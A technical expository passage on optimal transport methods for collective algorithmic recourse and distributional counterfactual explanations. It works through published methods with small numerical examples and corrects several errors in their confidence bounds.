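Every transport problem has a dual problem, whose unknowns are prices. With $P$ for the refused population and $Q$ for the target, it is

$$\max_{\varphi,\psi}\ \int\varphi\,dP-\int\psi\,dQ\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(x)-\psi(y)\le c(x,y),$$

and under the conditions that guarantee an optimal plan, its value equals the least total cost. Ehyaei and colleagues interpret it as a market in loans. Intermediaries buy a loan meant for someone in state $y$ from the bank at price $\psi(y)$ and sell it to a refused applicant in state $x$ at price $\varphi(x)$. If their margin exceeded $c(x,y)$, the applicant would rather do the work of moving from $x$ to $y$, so the constraint caps the margin. The intermediaries' highest possible profit is then exactly what the population would spend on changing itself.

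In the two-person example, if the price at 4 is zero, the price at 2 can be anything from 8 to 12. At a price of 10, the applicants at 0 and 1 pay 14 and 9, and the profit is 14 + 9 − 10 = 13, which equals the cost of the best plan. The same prices can serve as charges for the places. The person at 0 would pay 4 + 10 = 14 to go to 2 and 16 to go to 4, while the person at 1 would pay 1 + 10 = 11 to go to 2 and 9 to go to 4, so both would choose the place the plan assigns them. Without a charge, the person at 1 is better off ignoring the advice and going to 2, as long as sharing 2 with the other person adds less than 8 to their cost.

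Ehyaei and colleagues suggest estimating the ground cost from market prices, by setting $c(x,y)=\varphi(x)-\psi(y)$, instead of choosing it by judgement. This equality holds only for the moves that the optimal plan recommends. For other moves, the price difference is only a lower bound on the cost. For example, moving the person at 1 to the place at 2 takes an effort of 1, but the price difference is 9 − 10 = −1.

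### Computing the plan by scaling a table

A linear program gives the exact plan but becomes slow for long lists. The preprint instead uses entropic regularisation, which adds a term that favours spreading mass over many entries:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}c_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij},$$

with the row and column sums fixed as before. The solution always has the form

$$\pi_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-c_{ij}/\varepsilon}\,v_j .$$

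Only one factor per row and one per column remain unknown. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows of the table $e^{-c_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ to the right sums, then the columns, and repeating. With $n$ people and $n$ places, each pass takes on the order of $n^2$ operations because it visits every entry once.

For the two people, each with mass 1/2, and $\varepsilon=2$, the table develops like this:

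| | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first row step | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.491 | 0.009 |
| After the first column step | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.440 |
| After the second row step | 0.403 | 0.097 | 0.180 | 0.320 |
| After the second column step | 0.345 | 0.116 | 0.155 | 0.384 |
| Limit | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.366 |

The first row step puts 99% of the mass at 2, because the algorithm has not yet limited how much mass each point can receive. The column step corrects this but upsets the row sums, and these corrections shrink with each pass. In the limit, the person at 0 goes to 2 with probability 0.366/0.5 = 0.73. For general $\varepsilon$ the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2/\varepsilon})$, which is 0.98 at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

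The preprint gives the starting table as $e^{-\varepsilon C}$, but its objective leads to $e^{-C/\varepsilon}$. Using the printed formula swaps the two results, incorrectly giving 0.98 at a strength of 2 and 0.73 at a strength of 0.5.

At $\varepsilon=2$ the person at 1 has a 27% chance of being sent to the nearby place. That chance comes from the regularisation used to speed up the computation, not from the model or the population, since the exact plan gives it probability zero. The regularised plan also takes more total effort, about 14.1 instead of 13. Anyone drawing advice from a Sinkhorn plan should keep $\varepsilon$ small compared with the differences in effort between assignments.

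### Why the accepted population serves as an equilibrium

The preprint leaves the choice of $\delta$ open. According to Ehyaei and colleagues, choosing it properly would require a model of how crowding changes costs, which the 2025 version provides. In this model, $S(x)$ is the resources available in state $x$, and $U(x,t)$ is the density of people there at time $t$. At equilibrium, density is proportional to resources, because otherwise resources per person would differ between states and people would have a reason to move.

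If the accepted population is already in equilibrium, its density $p^+$ reveals how the resources are distributed. New arrivals with the same distribution raise the density everywhere by the same factor and leave the proportions intact. The chi-squared penalty measures the departure from this state. With $q(y)$ for the share of moved people who arrive at $y$, it can be rewritten as

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p^+(y)}-1 .$$

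The ratio $q(y)/p^+(y)$ measures the crowding at $y$ relative to its resources, and the sum averages this ratio over the people who move. If all three applicants in the income example go to 5, that state receives three times its share of people, and the penalty is 2. If one applicant goes to each of 5, 7 and 9, the penalty is 0.

The full objective is

$$\min_T\ \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,c\bigl(x,T(x)\bigr)^a\Bigr)^{1/a}+\lambda\,D_{\chi^2},$$

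where the expectation runs over the refused population, $T$ must send everyone to an approved state and $D_{\chi^2}$ is the penalty above. With $a=1$ the effort term is the average effort. Larger values of $a$ give more weight to the people with the heaviest burdens, so the exponent is one place where an analyst can protect someone like the person at 1.

The preprint contains a further argument for following the crowd. Suppose each state gives a person some utility every year, a loan adds $l$ per year in approved states, and people can put only a limited effort into changing each year, so that costlier moves take longer. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of moving from $x$ to $y$ in $t$ years is proportional to

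$$\gamma^{t}\,\bigl(u(y)+l-u(x)\bigr).$$

Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $l=2$. A state one year away that raises utility by 1 is worth $0.9 \cdot (2+1) = 2.7$, and a state three years away that raises it by 3 is worth $0.9^3 \cdot (2+3) \approx 3.6$. An ordinary counterfactual recommends the nearer state because it ignores $u$. Nobody can observe $u$ directly, but people who are at least partly rational move more often to states they value. The logarithm of how often they make a move therefore measures its value.

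This argument needs data on how people move, which Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge would take longitudinal studies to collect. Instead of such data, they use a transport plan between the refused and accepted populations, assuming that the population is stationary. A single snapshot of the population cannot confirm that assumption, because the same densities could result from people moving freely or from nobody moving.

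A state may have low density because it offers little, because a barrier keeps people out, or because earlier versions of the classifier rejected the people in it. Low density is a reason for caution in all three cases, but using density as a quota can preserve past exclusion. If a bank used to accept few self-employed people, matching the accepted population steers refused self-employed applicants towards salaried jobs, even if the current model treats both kinds of work alike.

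### Letting the totals give way

A map may be unable to produce the best trade-off between effort and crowding, so Ehyaei and colleagues replace it with a plan whose row sums still equal the refused population. In the two-person example with $a=1$, the best map sends both people to 2 when $\lambda$ is below 4, and sends the person at 1 to 4 when $\lambda$ is above 4. The best plan changes gradually once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, sending the person at 1 to 4 with probability $1-2/\lambda$. This probability is one half at $\lambda=4$ and three quarters at $\lambda=8$, but it never reaches 1, so the plan never quite reaches the balanced assignment.

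The next step softens the row sums as well:

$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\ \Bigl(\int c^a\,d\pi\Bigr)^{1/a}+\lambda_1 D\bigl(\pi_1\,\|\,P\bigr)+\lambda_2 D_{\chi^2}\bigl(\pi_2\,\|\,P^+\bigr).$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the row and column totals, $P^+$ is the accepted population, and $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. This is unbalanced optimal transport, in which mass can appear or vanish, subject to a penalty. The only remaining hard constraint is that no entry may be negative, so a projected-gradient solver can take a gradient descent step and then set any negative entries to zero. For $m$ refused people, $n$ accepted people and $T$ iterations, Ehyaei and colleagues give a running time of order $Tmn$.

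If the penalty on the column totals is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a small change to Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the entropically regularised problem. The modified algorithm raises each update of the row factors to the power $\lambda_1/(\varepsilon+\lambda_1)$ and each update of the column factors to the power $\lambda_2/(\varepsilon+\lambda_2)$. At $\lambda_2=0$ the column exponent is zero, so the column factors stay at 1 and people go wherever their transport cost is lowest. As $\lambda_2$ grows, the column exponent approaches 1 and the column update approaches that of the ordinary algorithm.

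Softening the row sums can give less weight to people who have further to go. Suppose $a=1$ and $\lambda_2=0$, so that both people in the example go to 2. Someone whose move costs $c$ then keeps a fraction $e^{-c/\lambda_1}$ of their weight in the plan. With $\lambda_1=4$, the person at 1 keeps 78% and the person at 0 keeps 37%. Dividing each row by its sum still produces advice for everyone, which hides the loss, but the crowding term has been computed for a smaller population than the one that will receive the advice. A large $\lambda_1$ avoids the problem. With $\lambda_1=400$, the person at 0 keeps 99%.

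Once the transport plan is stored, an operator can explain a decision by looking up the person's row, without a new search. Anyone who applies later has no row, because the plan covers only the people it was computed for.

Dobiczek (2025) presents a way to limit the side effects of recourse without a joint plan. State-of-the-art recourse methods substantially shift both the population and the retrained model, and Dobiczek argues that stakeholders should share the burden of these shifts. The remedy adds a penalty to each person's search. One version penalises destinations where the model's loss for the desired label is high, and another penalises distance from a central point of the target class. These searches are easy to run separately, but they cannot account for how many people are going to the same place. In the two-person example, the centre of the accepted places is 3, where there is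 nobody. A strong enough penalty on distance from that point sends both people there.

### The simulations and the benchmark tests

In the preprint's simulations, Ehyaei and colleagues test three classifiers, with straight, wavy and circular boundaries, on a two-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). With $\delta=0.2$, they draw 100 points from the refused population and 100 from the band, and compare the transport plan with sending each refused point to its nearest approved point. At $\lambda_2=0$, the unbalanced plan resembles this nearest-point assignment. As $\lambda_2$ rises to 1, the transported points match the target more closely and the total effort grows.

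The useful range of $\lambda_2$ depends on the units of cost. The simulated features mostly lie within about one unit of each other, so a penalty weight of 1 is large compared with typical squared distances. In the two-person example, where efforts run from 1 to 16, the same weight would barely change anyone's destination.

These simulations measure the effort the collective plan requires but not its benefits. Ehyaei and colleagues say they used only synthetic data for this reason, since on a real dataset they could report only how much more effort their method requires than the classical one.

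The 2025 tests add a measure of competition. Ehyaei and colleagues compare the cost of competition, the cost of recourse and the total cost on four datasets. Adult contains census records with income labels, COMPAS contains criminal defendants with reoffending labels, HELOC contains applicants for home-equity credit, and Moons is a synthetic set of two interlocking crescents. The rival methods are Wachter's original search and five later ones:

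| Method | How it searches |
|---|---|
| GS (Growing Spheres) | Outward from the person until it finds an approved point |
| CLUE and CCHVAE | In the compressed space of a generative model, to stay near real data |
| FOCUS | By gradients through a smoothed version of a tree ensemble |
| ROAR | For changes that remain valid if the model shifts |

The HELOC comparison omits ROAR. Ehyaei and colleagues report advantages over existing recourse methods, particularly on collective objectives.

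The method should reduce competition more than the six other methods do, since none of them takes other people's moves into account. It is at a disadvantage on the cost of recourse, because no collective plan can require less effort than an exact individual search with the same cost function. It can still require less effort than methods that search inexactly or accept longer moves to stay near the data. Any advantage in total cost over an exact search must come from reduced competition, and its size depends on how heavily crowding is weighted relative to effort.

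### A route as well as a destination

A move that takes years calls for intermediate goals. Given an optimal map $T$ for squared distance, the path-guided version of the method places each person at time $t$ between 0 and 1 at

$$T_t(x)=(1-t)\,x+t\,T(x).$$

Everyone travels in a straight line at constant speed, and the whole population follows a shortest path between the refused and target distributions, as measured by $W_2$. People with different destinations do not collide on the way. By the monotonicity of optimal maps, the squared distance between two people at time $t$ is at least

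$$(1-t)^2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+t^2\,\lVert T(x)-T(x')\rVert^2,$$

so halfway through they are still at least half as far apart as at the start.

Ehyaei and colleagues find the map with the back-and-forth method, which alternates gradient steps on two equivalent forms of the dual problem. On a grid of $n$ points, each iteration needs memory proportional to $n$ and time proportional to $n\log n$. The method is limited to a few features because the grid grows exponentially with their number. With 100 points per axis, two features need 10,000 grid points and ten features need $10^{20}$.

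The intermediate states can fall in regions with no data, which the method is meant to avoid. Halfway from 1, 2 and 3 to 5, 7 and 9, the three applicants would have incomes of 3, 4.5 and 6. Nobody in the data earns 4.5, because it lies in the gap between refused and accepted incomes. If that gap reflects a barrier, the straight route runs into it. Features such as occupation have no halfway point.

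A route also shows the person following it the conflict between individual and collective cost. In the two-person example, the person at 1 travels to 4 and passes 2 after a third of the journey. The bank would approve them there, and they travel the remaining two thirds only to leave the place at 2 free for the other person.

### What the person learns about the model

An ordinary counterfactual shows that the model accepts the recommended state and that no smaller change would be enough. A collective recommendation shows only that the model accepts the recommended state, so a person at 1 who is told to move to 4 does not learn whether 2 or 3 would have been enough.

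Ehyaei and colleagues consider this a security advantage. Each ordinary counterfactual reveals a region around the applicant where the model refuses everyone, and someone who collects enough of them can reconstruct the decision boundary. Collective recommendations also depend on the population and on other people's costs, which makes the reconstruction harder. However, this protection works by making each explanation less informative about the model, so honest applicants also learn less.

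When the target is the whole accepted population, the classifier affects the plan only through the labels it gives to the people on the list, so the method also works with black-box models. In the two-person example, thresholds of 1.1 and 1.9 produce the same plan, whereas an ordinary counterfactual would move with the threshold. If the accepted person at 4 had been at 6, the advice to the person at 1 would change from 4 to 6, even with the same model.

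Ehyaei and colleagues would answer that pointing someone to the nearest approved state is of little use if that state is crowded or unreachable, and that $\lambda$ lets the operator choose how far to depart from it. This is a good defence of the method as advice where places are limited, but the destination still does not explain the decision. A bank could avoid the confusion by telling the person at 1 that 2 would have been enough for approval, and that the plan suggests 4 because someone else needs the place at 2.

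## Stating the problem for samples, with confidence bounds

Output matching takes the model into account, because its target is a distribution of the model's own outputs. Cao and colleagues limit both the input and output distances, and call their version distributional counterfactual explanation. Analysts usually know the factual population and the target only through samples, so Cao and colleagues also give confidence bounds for the two distances. These bounds cover less than the paper claims, and the printed formula for them is missing a square.

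### The program line by line

Let $X'$ be the list of factual inputs, $X$ the new list to be found, $f(X)$ the model's outputs on it and $R$ the target distribution of outputs. The problem is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{X,\,\rho}\quad & \rho\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \rho\le \Pr\bigl[SW_2^2(X,X')<U_x\bigr],\\
& \rho\le \Pr\bigl[W_2^2(f(X),R)<U_y\bigr],\\
& \rho\ge 1-\alpha/2 ,
\end{aligned}$$

where $SW_2$ is the sliced Wasserstein distance. The threshold $U_x$ limits how far the inputs may move, and $U_y$ limits how far the outputs may miss the target. Both are in squared units, so $U_y=0.04$ allows a root-mean-square gap of 0.2 between matched scores.

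The variable $\rho$, which Cao and colleagues write as $P$, is a single number that cannot exceed either probability, so maximising it raises the smaller of the two. The last line sets a minimum for $\rho$. Cao and colleagues use $\alpha=0.1$ in their experiments, so each distance has to stay below its threshold with a probability of at least 95%. The probability that both do so together can be as low as 90%, because each constraint may fail 5% of the time and the failures may fall on different occasions. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps this program and replaces the solver, but it describes the last line as guaranteeing that both constraints hold together with probability $1-\alpha/2$, which the program does not require.

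The two thresholds compete. In the earlier income example, where scores are incomes divided by 10, matching the target scores exactly takes a shift of 4, which is a squared input distance of 16. Allowing a score gap of 0.2 reduces the shift to 2 and the squared distance to 4. By the triangle inequality, no list can satisfy both constraints here unless

$$\sqrt{U_x}+10\sqrt{U_y}>4 .$$

With several features and a complicated model, no one can work out such a condition in advance. If a search finds no solution, the thresholds may be incompatible, or the search may have missed one.

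Both distances compare whole populations, so if the applicants at 1 and 3 swapped incomes, the input distance would be zero. $U_x$ therefore limits how much the population's make-up changes, but not how much any one person changes.

The randomness behind the probabilities must also come from sampling, because the distance between two fixed lists is a fixed number. The lists stand for larger populations, and other draws would have given other distances. Cao and colleagues therefore compute an upper confidence limit for each population distance and accept the new list if both limits are within their thresholds. They present this test as equivalent to the probability constraints, but it is sufficient but not necessary, because a limit may exceed its threshold just because the sample is small. Their algorithm also keeps $\alpha$ fixed, so it checks the minimum level but doesn't compute the largest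 $\rho$.

### Measuring the input distance by slices

Sorting is enough for the outputs, which are single numbers. For inputs with $d$ features, Cao and colleagues use the sliced distance, which averages the squared distance between projections over all directions $\theta$:

$$SW_2^2(P,Q)=\int W_2^2(\theta_\#P,\theta_\#Q)\,d\sigma(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is a unit vector, $\theta_\#P$ is the distribution of $\theta\cdot x$ when $x$ follows $P$, and $\sigma$ is the uniform distribution over directions. In practice one averages over $N$ random directions. Computing the distance along each direction requires only sorting the projected samples, and each projected distribution has quantiles, which the confidence limits require.

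Slicing divides the squared distance by at least $d$. If everyone moves by the same vector $v$, the ordinary squared distance is $\lVert v\rVert^2$ and the sliced one is $\lVert v\rVert^2/d$, because a random direction captures on average $1/d$ of the squared length. With 20 standardised features, a threshold of $U_x=0.05$ therefore allows the whole population to move by one standard deviation on one feature. An analyst who adds features without lowering $U_x$ allows longer moves.

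A small number of directions gives a rough average. For a common shift in many dimensions, the relative error is about $\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 45% with 10 directions and 4.5% with 1,000. Using the same directions throughout a search causes a worse problem. Ten directions in a 20-feature space leave at least ten dimensions in which people can move without changing the computed distance, and a search that tries to change the outputs while keeping that distance small will tend to use them. Drawing new directions for the final check would expose such moves.

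Cao and colleagues defend slicing partly by its sample complexity, meaning how fast the error falls as the sample grows. They rely on a result by Nadjahi and colleagues that if the expected error in estimating any one-dimensional squared distance from $n$ points is at most $\xi(n)$, the same bound holds for the sliced squared distance, whatever the number of features. The bound carries over because the sliced error is at most an average of one-dimensional errors.

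The result applies only to the sliced distance and doesn't make the ordinary Wasserstein distance between high-dimensional populations any easier to estimate from a sample. *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Manole, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2022) compares how quickly each distance between a sample and its own population shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows. With $d$ features, the ordinary distance can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$, so with 20 features, halving it can take about a million times as many points. The trimmed sliced distance, which leaves out the extreme ranks, shrinks at close to $n^{-1/2}$ when the projected populations have no gaps or very thin stretches, so halving it takes about four times as many points. With gaps, the guaranteed rate for squared cost falls to $n^{-1/4}$, and halving the distance can take sixteen times as many.

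A rate without $d$ in the exponent can still have $d$ in its constant. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* derives fast rates for log-concave populations (those whose log-density is concave, such as Gaussians), with constants that depend explicitly on the dimension. The sample complexity result does not cover how many directions to draw or how hard it is to find the new list.

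### From ranks to a confidence limit

Suppose we have $n$ independent draws from a population of single numbers. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the population at or below $x$, and $F_n(x)$ the same share in the sample. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, with probability at least $1-\alpha/2$,

$$|F_n(x)-F(x)|\le\beta_n\ \text{ for every } x,\qquad \beta_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

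An error in shares is an error in ranks, so the same event puts a band around every quantile:

$$F_n^{-1}(u-\beta_n)\ \le\ F^{-1}(u)\ \le\ F_n^{-1}(u+\beta_n).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 100 points, $\beta_n$ is about 0.136. The population median then lies somewhere between the sample's 36th and 64th percentiles.

Now let $F$ describe the model's outputs and $G$ the target, each with a sample of $n$ points. When both bands hold, the gap $|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)|$ is at most

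$$D(u)=\max\bigl\{F_n^{-1}(u+\beta_n)-G_n^{-1}(u-\beta_n),\ \ G_n^{-1}(u+\beta_n)-F_n^{-1}(u-\beta_n)\bigr\}.$$

This takes the top of one band and the bottom of the other, whichever way round gives the larger gap. Squaring it and averaging over the ranks should give a limit on the squared distance, but the ends cause trouble. At ranks below $\beta_n$, the level $u-\beta_n$ is negative and the band has no lower end, and the top ranks have the same problem in reverse. The remedy is to choose a trimming constant $\delta$ larger than $\beta_n$ and leave out the ranks below $\delta$ and above $1-\delta$. The result, which Manole and colleagues prove for any power $r\ge 1$ of the distance, is

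$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\int_\delta^{1-\delta}\bigl|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\bigr|^2du\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-2\delta}\int_\delta^{1-\delta}D(u)^2\,du$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The left-hand side is the trimmed squared distance.

On the input side, the limits must hold for all $N$ directions at once. If each limit fails with probability at most $\alpha/N$, the probability that any of them fails is at most $\alpha$. This Bonferroni correction replaces $\log(4/\alpha)$ with $\log(4N/\alpha)$ in the shift. Averaging the $N$ limits gives a limit for the average over those directions. The numbers for $\alpha=0.1$ are as follows.

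| Points | Shift for one distance | Ranks trimmed | Shift with 10 directions | Ranks trimmed | Limit for identical samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 27% | 0.173 | 35% | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 8.6% | 0.055 | 11% | 0.0074 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 2.7% | 0.017 | 3.5% | 0.00074 |

The trimmed shares are minimums and count both ends. The last column gives the limit for a single distance, between two samples with the same scores, spread evenly from 0 to 1. That distance is zero, but $D(u)$ is $2\beta_n$ at every rank, so the limit is $4\beta_n^2$. With 100 points, an analyst who sets $U_y$ below 0.074 will reject even a perfect match of such scores. With fewer than eight points, $\beta_n$ exceeds one half and no trimming constant gives a finite limit.

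The limit falls more slowly with sample size when there are gaps between the outputs. If half the outputs are 0 and half are 1 in both samples, $D(u)$ equals 1 at every rank within $\beta_n$ of the middle, because the band there reaches across the gap. The limit is about 0.37 with 100 points and 0.028 with 10,000, a 13-fold drop. For evenly spread outputs, the same increase in data reduces the limit 100-fold.

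Adding directions widens the bands slowly. With 100 points, going from 10 to 1,000 directions raises the shift from 0.173 to 0.230, which means trimming at least 46% of the ranks, but it also brings the average over directions much closer to the true sliced distance. A small sample can't support both many directions and a limit that covers most of the population.

### What the trimmed ranks can hide

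Trimming removes the people about whom the sample contains the least information, and they can account for most of the squared distance. Suppose one person in a hundred has to move by 100 units and nobody else moves. The squared distance is 100, but a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who has to move. Manole and colleagues point out that inference about the untrimmed distance is impossible without an assumption about the tails.

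Trimming can also hide failures of validity. Suppose the target is approval for everyone, and the model approves all 100 independent counterfactual inputs in a sample. Every sample quantile is then 1, so the limit on the trimmed distance is zero. But the DKW inequality allows up to 13.6% of the population behind the sample to be refused, and all of those people could be in the trimmed ranks. Counting the approvals directly is better for this question. By the exact binomial calculation, 100 approvals out of 100 put the refused share below about 3% with 95% confidence.

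Trimming is unnecessary when the outputs have known bounds, as they often do. Manole and colleagues note that known limits on the quantiles can be used wherever the band is unbounded. For approvals coded as 0 and 1, the lower limit becomes 0 at the bottom ranks. In the example above, the limit on the full squared distance is then 0.136 instead of zero, which matches the share of people who might be refused.

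They also give a band that narrows towards the ends, based on the relative Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality. With 10,000 points and $\alpha=0.1$, the DKW band at the first percentile has no lower end, while the new band runs from the 0.24th to the 4th percentile. The new band is wider in the middle, running from the 42nd to the 58th percentile, compared with the 49th to the 51st for DKW. With this band, the trimming constant can shrink roughly like $\log n/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for DKW.

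### The missing square and the confidence level

Cao and colleagues print the limit with $D(u)$ where it should have $D(u)^2$. Their appendix describes squaring the limit on the quantile gap before integrating it, but the formulas there also lack the square. Manole and colleagues, whom they cite for the result, raise the gap to the same power as the cost. The square is also needed for the units to match. Recording incomes in thousands of pounds instead of tens of thousands multiplies a squared distance by 100 but the printed limit by only 10.

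Leaving out the square can make the limit too low or too high. For two large populations whose incomes differ by 4 at every rank, the squared distance is 16, but the printed limit approaches 4 as the samples grow. A change that should be rejected would then pass a threshold of 10. For scores between 0 and 1, $D(u)$ cannot exceed 1, so the printed limit is too high. For the identical scores with 100 points, it is 0.27 instead of 0.074. Gu and colleagues reuse the same bands and limits, so the correction matters for their solver too.

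Cao and colleagues also claim too high a confidence level for $D(u)$ when both lists are samples. They claim $1-\alpha/2$ because they count only failures at the upper ends of the two bands, but $D(u)$ uses the lower ends too. Each band may fail with probability $\alpha/2$, so the level is $1-\alpha$, as Manole and colleagues state for the same formula. With $\alpha=0.1$, the guaranteed level is 90% for each distance and 80% for the two together.

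The limit on the input side covers the average over the directions drawn, but Cao and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that it is not a finite-sample limit for the sliced distance itself. They describe the missing enlargement as a factor inversely proportional to $N$, but in Manole and colleagues' result it is an added term, $M_N/\sqrt N$, where $M_N$ grows with $N$. A larger $M_N$ widens the interval and lowers the chance that it misses the sliced distance because the directions were unrepresentative. The result also assumes that the directions were drawn independently of the two populations, which fails if a search has fitted the new list to those directions.

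### What the limits certify about an optimised list

The confidence bands assume independent draws. The factual inputs may meet this assumption if they were sampled at random, but the counterfactual inputs do not, because an optimiser chose them together using the factual inputs, the target and the model. They are not a random sample from any population, so there is no "counterfactual population" for a confidence limit to describe.

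Part of the guarantee still holds. The band around the target holds at all ranks at once, and whether it holds depends only on the target sample, so when it holds, it does so for every list the optimiser might pick, including one fitted closely to that sample. We can then treat the new list as a complete population whose quantiles we know exactly. With the square restored, we can state that the trimmed distance from these particular outputs to the target population is at most $U_y$, and that the trimmed distance from these particular inputs to the factual population, averaged over the chosen directions, is at most $U_x$. Only one band per distance can now fail, so each bound holds at the level Cao and colleagues state, $1-\alpha/2$, and both hold together at $1-\alpha$.

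On this reading, the limits are wider than necessary. A list that is known exactly needs no confidence band, so $D(u)$ can use its actual quantile and shift only the other sample. For the identical scores, $D(u)$ falls from $2\beta_n$ to $\beta_n$, and the limit falls to a quarter of its previous value, from 0.074 to 0.018 with 100 points. If the target is also known exactly, as when every output should be 1, the output distance needs no confidence limit.

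The surviving statement does not extend to new applicants. If a bank changes 100 applicants' files and certifies the result, the certificate covers only those 100 files. To draw conclusions about the next 10,000 applicants, the bank needs a rule that turns any factual input into a counterfactual one, and a fresh random sample on which to test it. Once the rule is fixed, the transformed inputs are independent draws and the bands apply. Each transformed input depends on its own original, but the argument remains valid because it adds the two bands' chances of failure, which does not require the two samples to be independent of each other.

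Other statistical tools do not avoid the problem. Cao and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by redrawing from the data, but this again treats the optimised list as a random sample. Tran and Schreuder (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, propose a permutation test, based on the sliced distance, for whether two samples come from the same population. It controls false alarms at any sample size. But a counterfactual list is meant to differ from the factual one, so it is more useful to know how large the difference is, which such a test does not establish.

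Entropic regularisation made the collective plans faster to compute, but the confidence limits cannot be derived in the same way for the regularised cost. That cost has no exact expression in terms of quantiles, so bands around the quantiles do not bound it. For the ordinary entropic cost, Cao and colleagues cite a central limit theorem and a proof that the bootstrap works, which both give approximate intervals for large samples. They know of no valid interval for the sliced entropic cost, even an approximate one.

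## Computing the counterfactual sample, with and without gradients

Cao and colleagues use a gradient method, Discount, to search for inputs that pass both confidence limits. It works only on models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, so it cannot handle random forests or other tree ensembles. For those models, Gu and colleagues built DISCOVER, which tries random edits to a few inputs at a time and keeps the best result.

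### The Discount loop

Both solvers minimise a weighted sum of two squared distances:

$$Q=(1-\eta)\,Q_x+\eta\,Q_y .$$

Here $Q_x$ is the sliced distance from the new inputs to the factual ones, $Q_y$ is the distance from the model's outputs to the target outputs, and $\eta$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Discount starts from a copy of the factual sample with a little random noise added, and then repeats five steps:

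1. Sort the new and factual inputs along each direction to match them by rank, and match the outputs to the target outputs in the same way.
2. Compute the upper confidence limits for both distances.
3. Set $\eta$ from the gap between each limit and its threshold.
4. Keep the matchings fixed and move every input a small step against the gradient of $Q$.
5. Stop if the inputs have barely moved.

At the end, Discount returns the new list if both limits are within their thresholds, and otherwise returns nothing.

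For person $i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{2}{n}\Bigl[(1-\eta)\,\frac1N\sum_{k}\bigl(\theta_k\cdot x_i-\theta_k\cdot x'_{k(i)}\bigr)\theta_k+\eta\,\bigl(f(x_i)-r_i\bigr)\nabla f(x_i)\Bigr],$$

where $x'_{k(i)}$ is the factual input matched to $x_i$ along direction $\theta_k$, and $r_i$ is the matched target output. The first term pulls a person back towards the factual population, though not necessarily towards their own starting point. The second term moves their output towards its target. In print, Cao and colleagues add up the $N$ directions instead of averaging them, so using more directions would give the inputs more weight. Gu and colleagues restore the division by $N$.

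The refused applicants in the earlier example have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, scores equal to income divided by 10, and target scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose that $U_x=5$ and $U_y=0.04$, that there is no starting noise, and that the lists are whole populations, so the limits equal the distances. At first only the output distance is too large, so $\eta$ is 1. With a step size of 10, the first step raises everyone's income by 0.27, and each later step closes about 7% of the remaining gap. After 11 steps, everyone's income has risen by 2.1 and both constraints hold.

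If $\eta$ stayed fixed, the applicants would settle at a common raise of $4\eta/(100-99\eta)$. The raise is 4 at $\eta=1$, 1.99 at $\eta=0.99$ and 0.04 at $\eta=0.5$. Both constraints hold only for $\eta$ between 0.990 and 0.992. The range is narrow because a unit of income changes the score by only 0.1, which makes the output term small compared with the input term. Cao and colleagues standardise numerical features, which makes the two terms easier to balance but does not put them on the same scale.

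### Setting the weight

Let $a$ be $U_x$ minus the input limit and $b$ be $U_y$ minus the output limit, so that a negative value means a violated constraint. If only one constraint fails, Discount gives priority to that one. Otherwise the rule is

$$\eta=\frac{b}{a+b}\ \text{ if both fail},\qquad \eta=\frac{a}{a+b}\ \text{ if both hold}.$$

With $a=-0.1$ and $b=-0.3$, the output constraint is violated more and gets a weight of 0.75. When both constraints hold, the one closer to its threshold gets more weight. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Lei You, one of Cao's co-authors, describes the aim as raising the smaller of the two gaps.

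The rule compares the gaps in their raw units. With thresholds of 0.4 for the inputs and 0.02 for the outputs, and each limit at half its threshold, $\eta$ is 0.95. Dividing each gap by its threshold first would give 0.5.

Discount uses interval narrowing to stop $\eta$ from swinging back and forth. It keeps $\eta$ in an interval $[l,r]$ and shortens the interval by a fraction $\kappa$ at every step, raising the lower end if $\eta$ is above the midpoint and lowering the upper end otherwise. In a run on cardiovascular data with a neural network, $\eta$ stayed at 1 until step 57, when the output limit first fell below its threshold. With $\kappa=0.05$, 57 such steps would shrink an interval of $[0,1]$ to about $[0.95,1]$, leaving the inputs at most 5% of the weight for the rest of the run. A smaller $\kappa$ avoids restricting $\eta$ so early.

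### What the convergence theorem gives

For a smooth model and a suitable step size, Cao and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps

$$\min_{t\le T}\lVert\nabla Q\rVert\ \le\ C\,\sqrt{\frac{Q_x^0+Q_y^0+(r-l)B/\kappa}{T+1}},$$

where $Q_x^0$ and $Q_y^0$ are the starting distances, $B$ is the largest value either distance can take, and $C$ depends on the model's smoothness. Halving the bound takes about four times as many steps, and a smaller $\kappa$ loosens it. The theorem guarantees that at least one list along the way has a small gradient. It does not guarantee that this list is a global optimum or that it satisfies either constraint.

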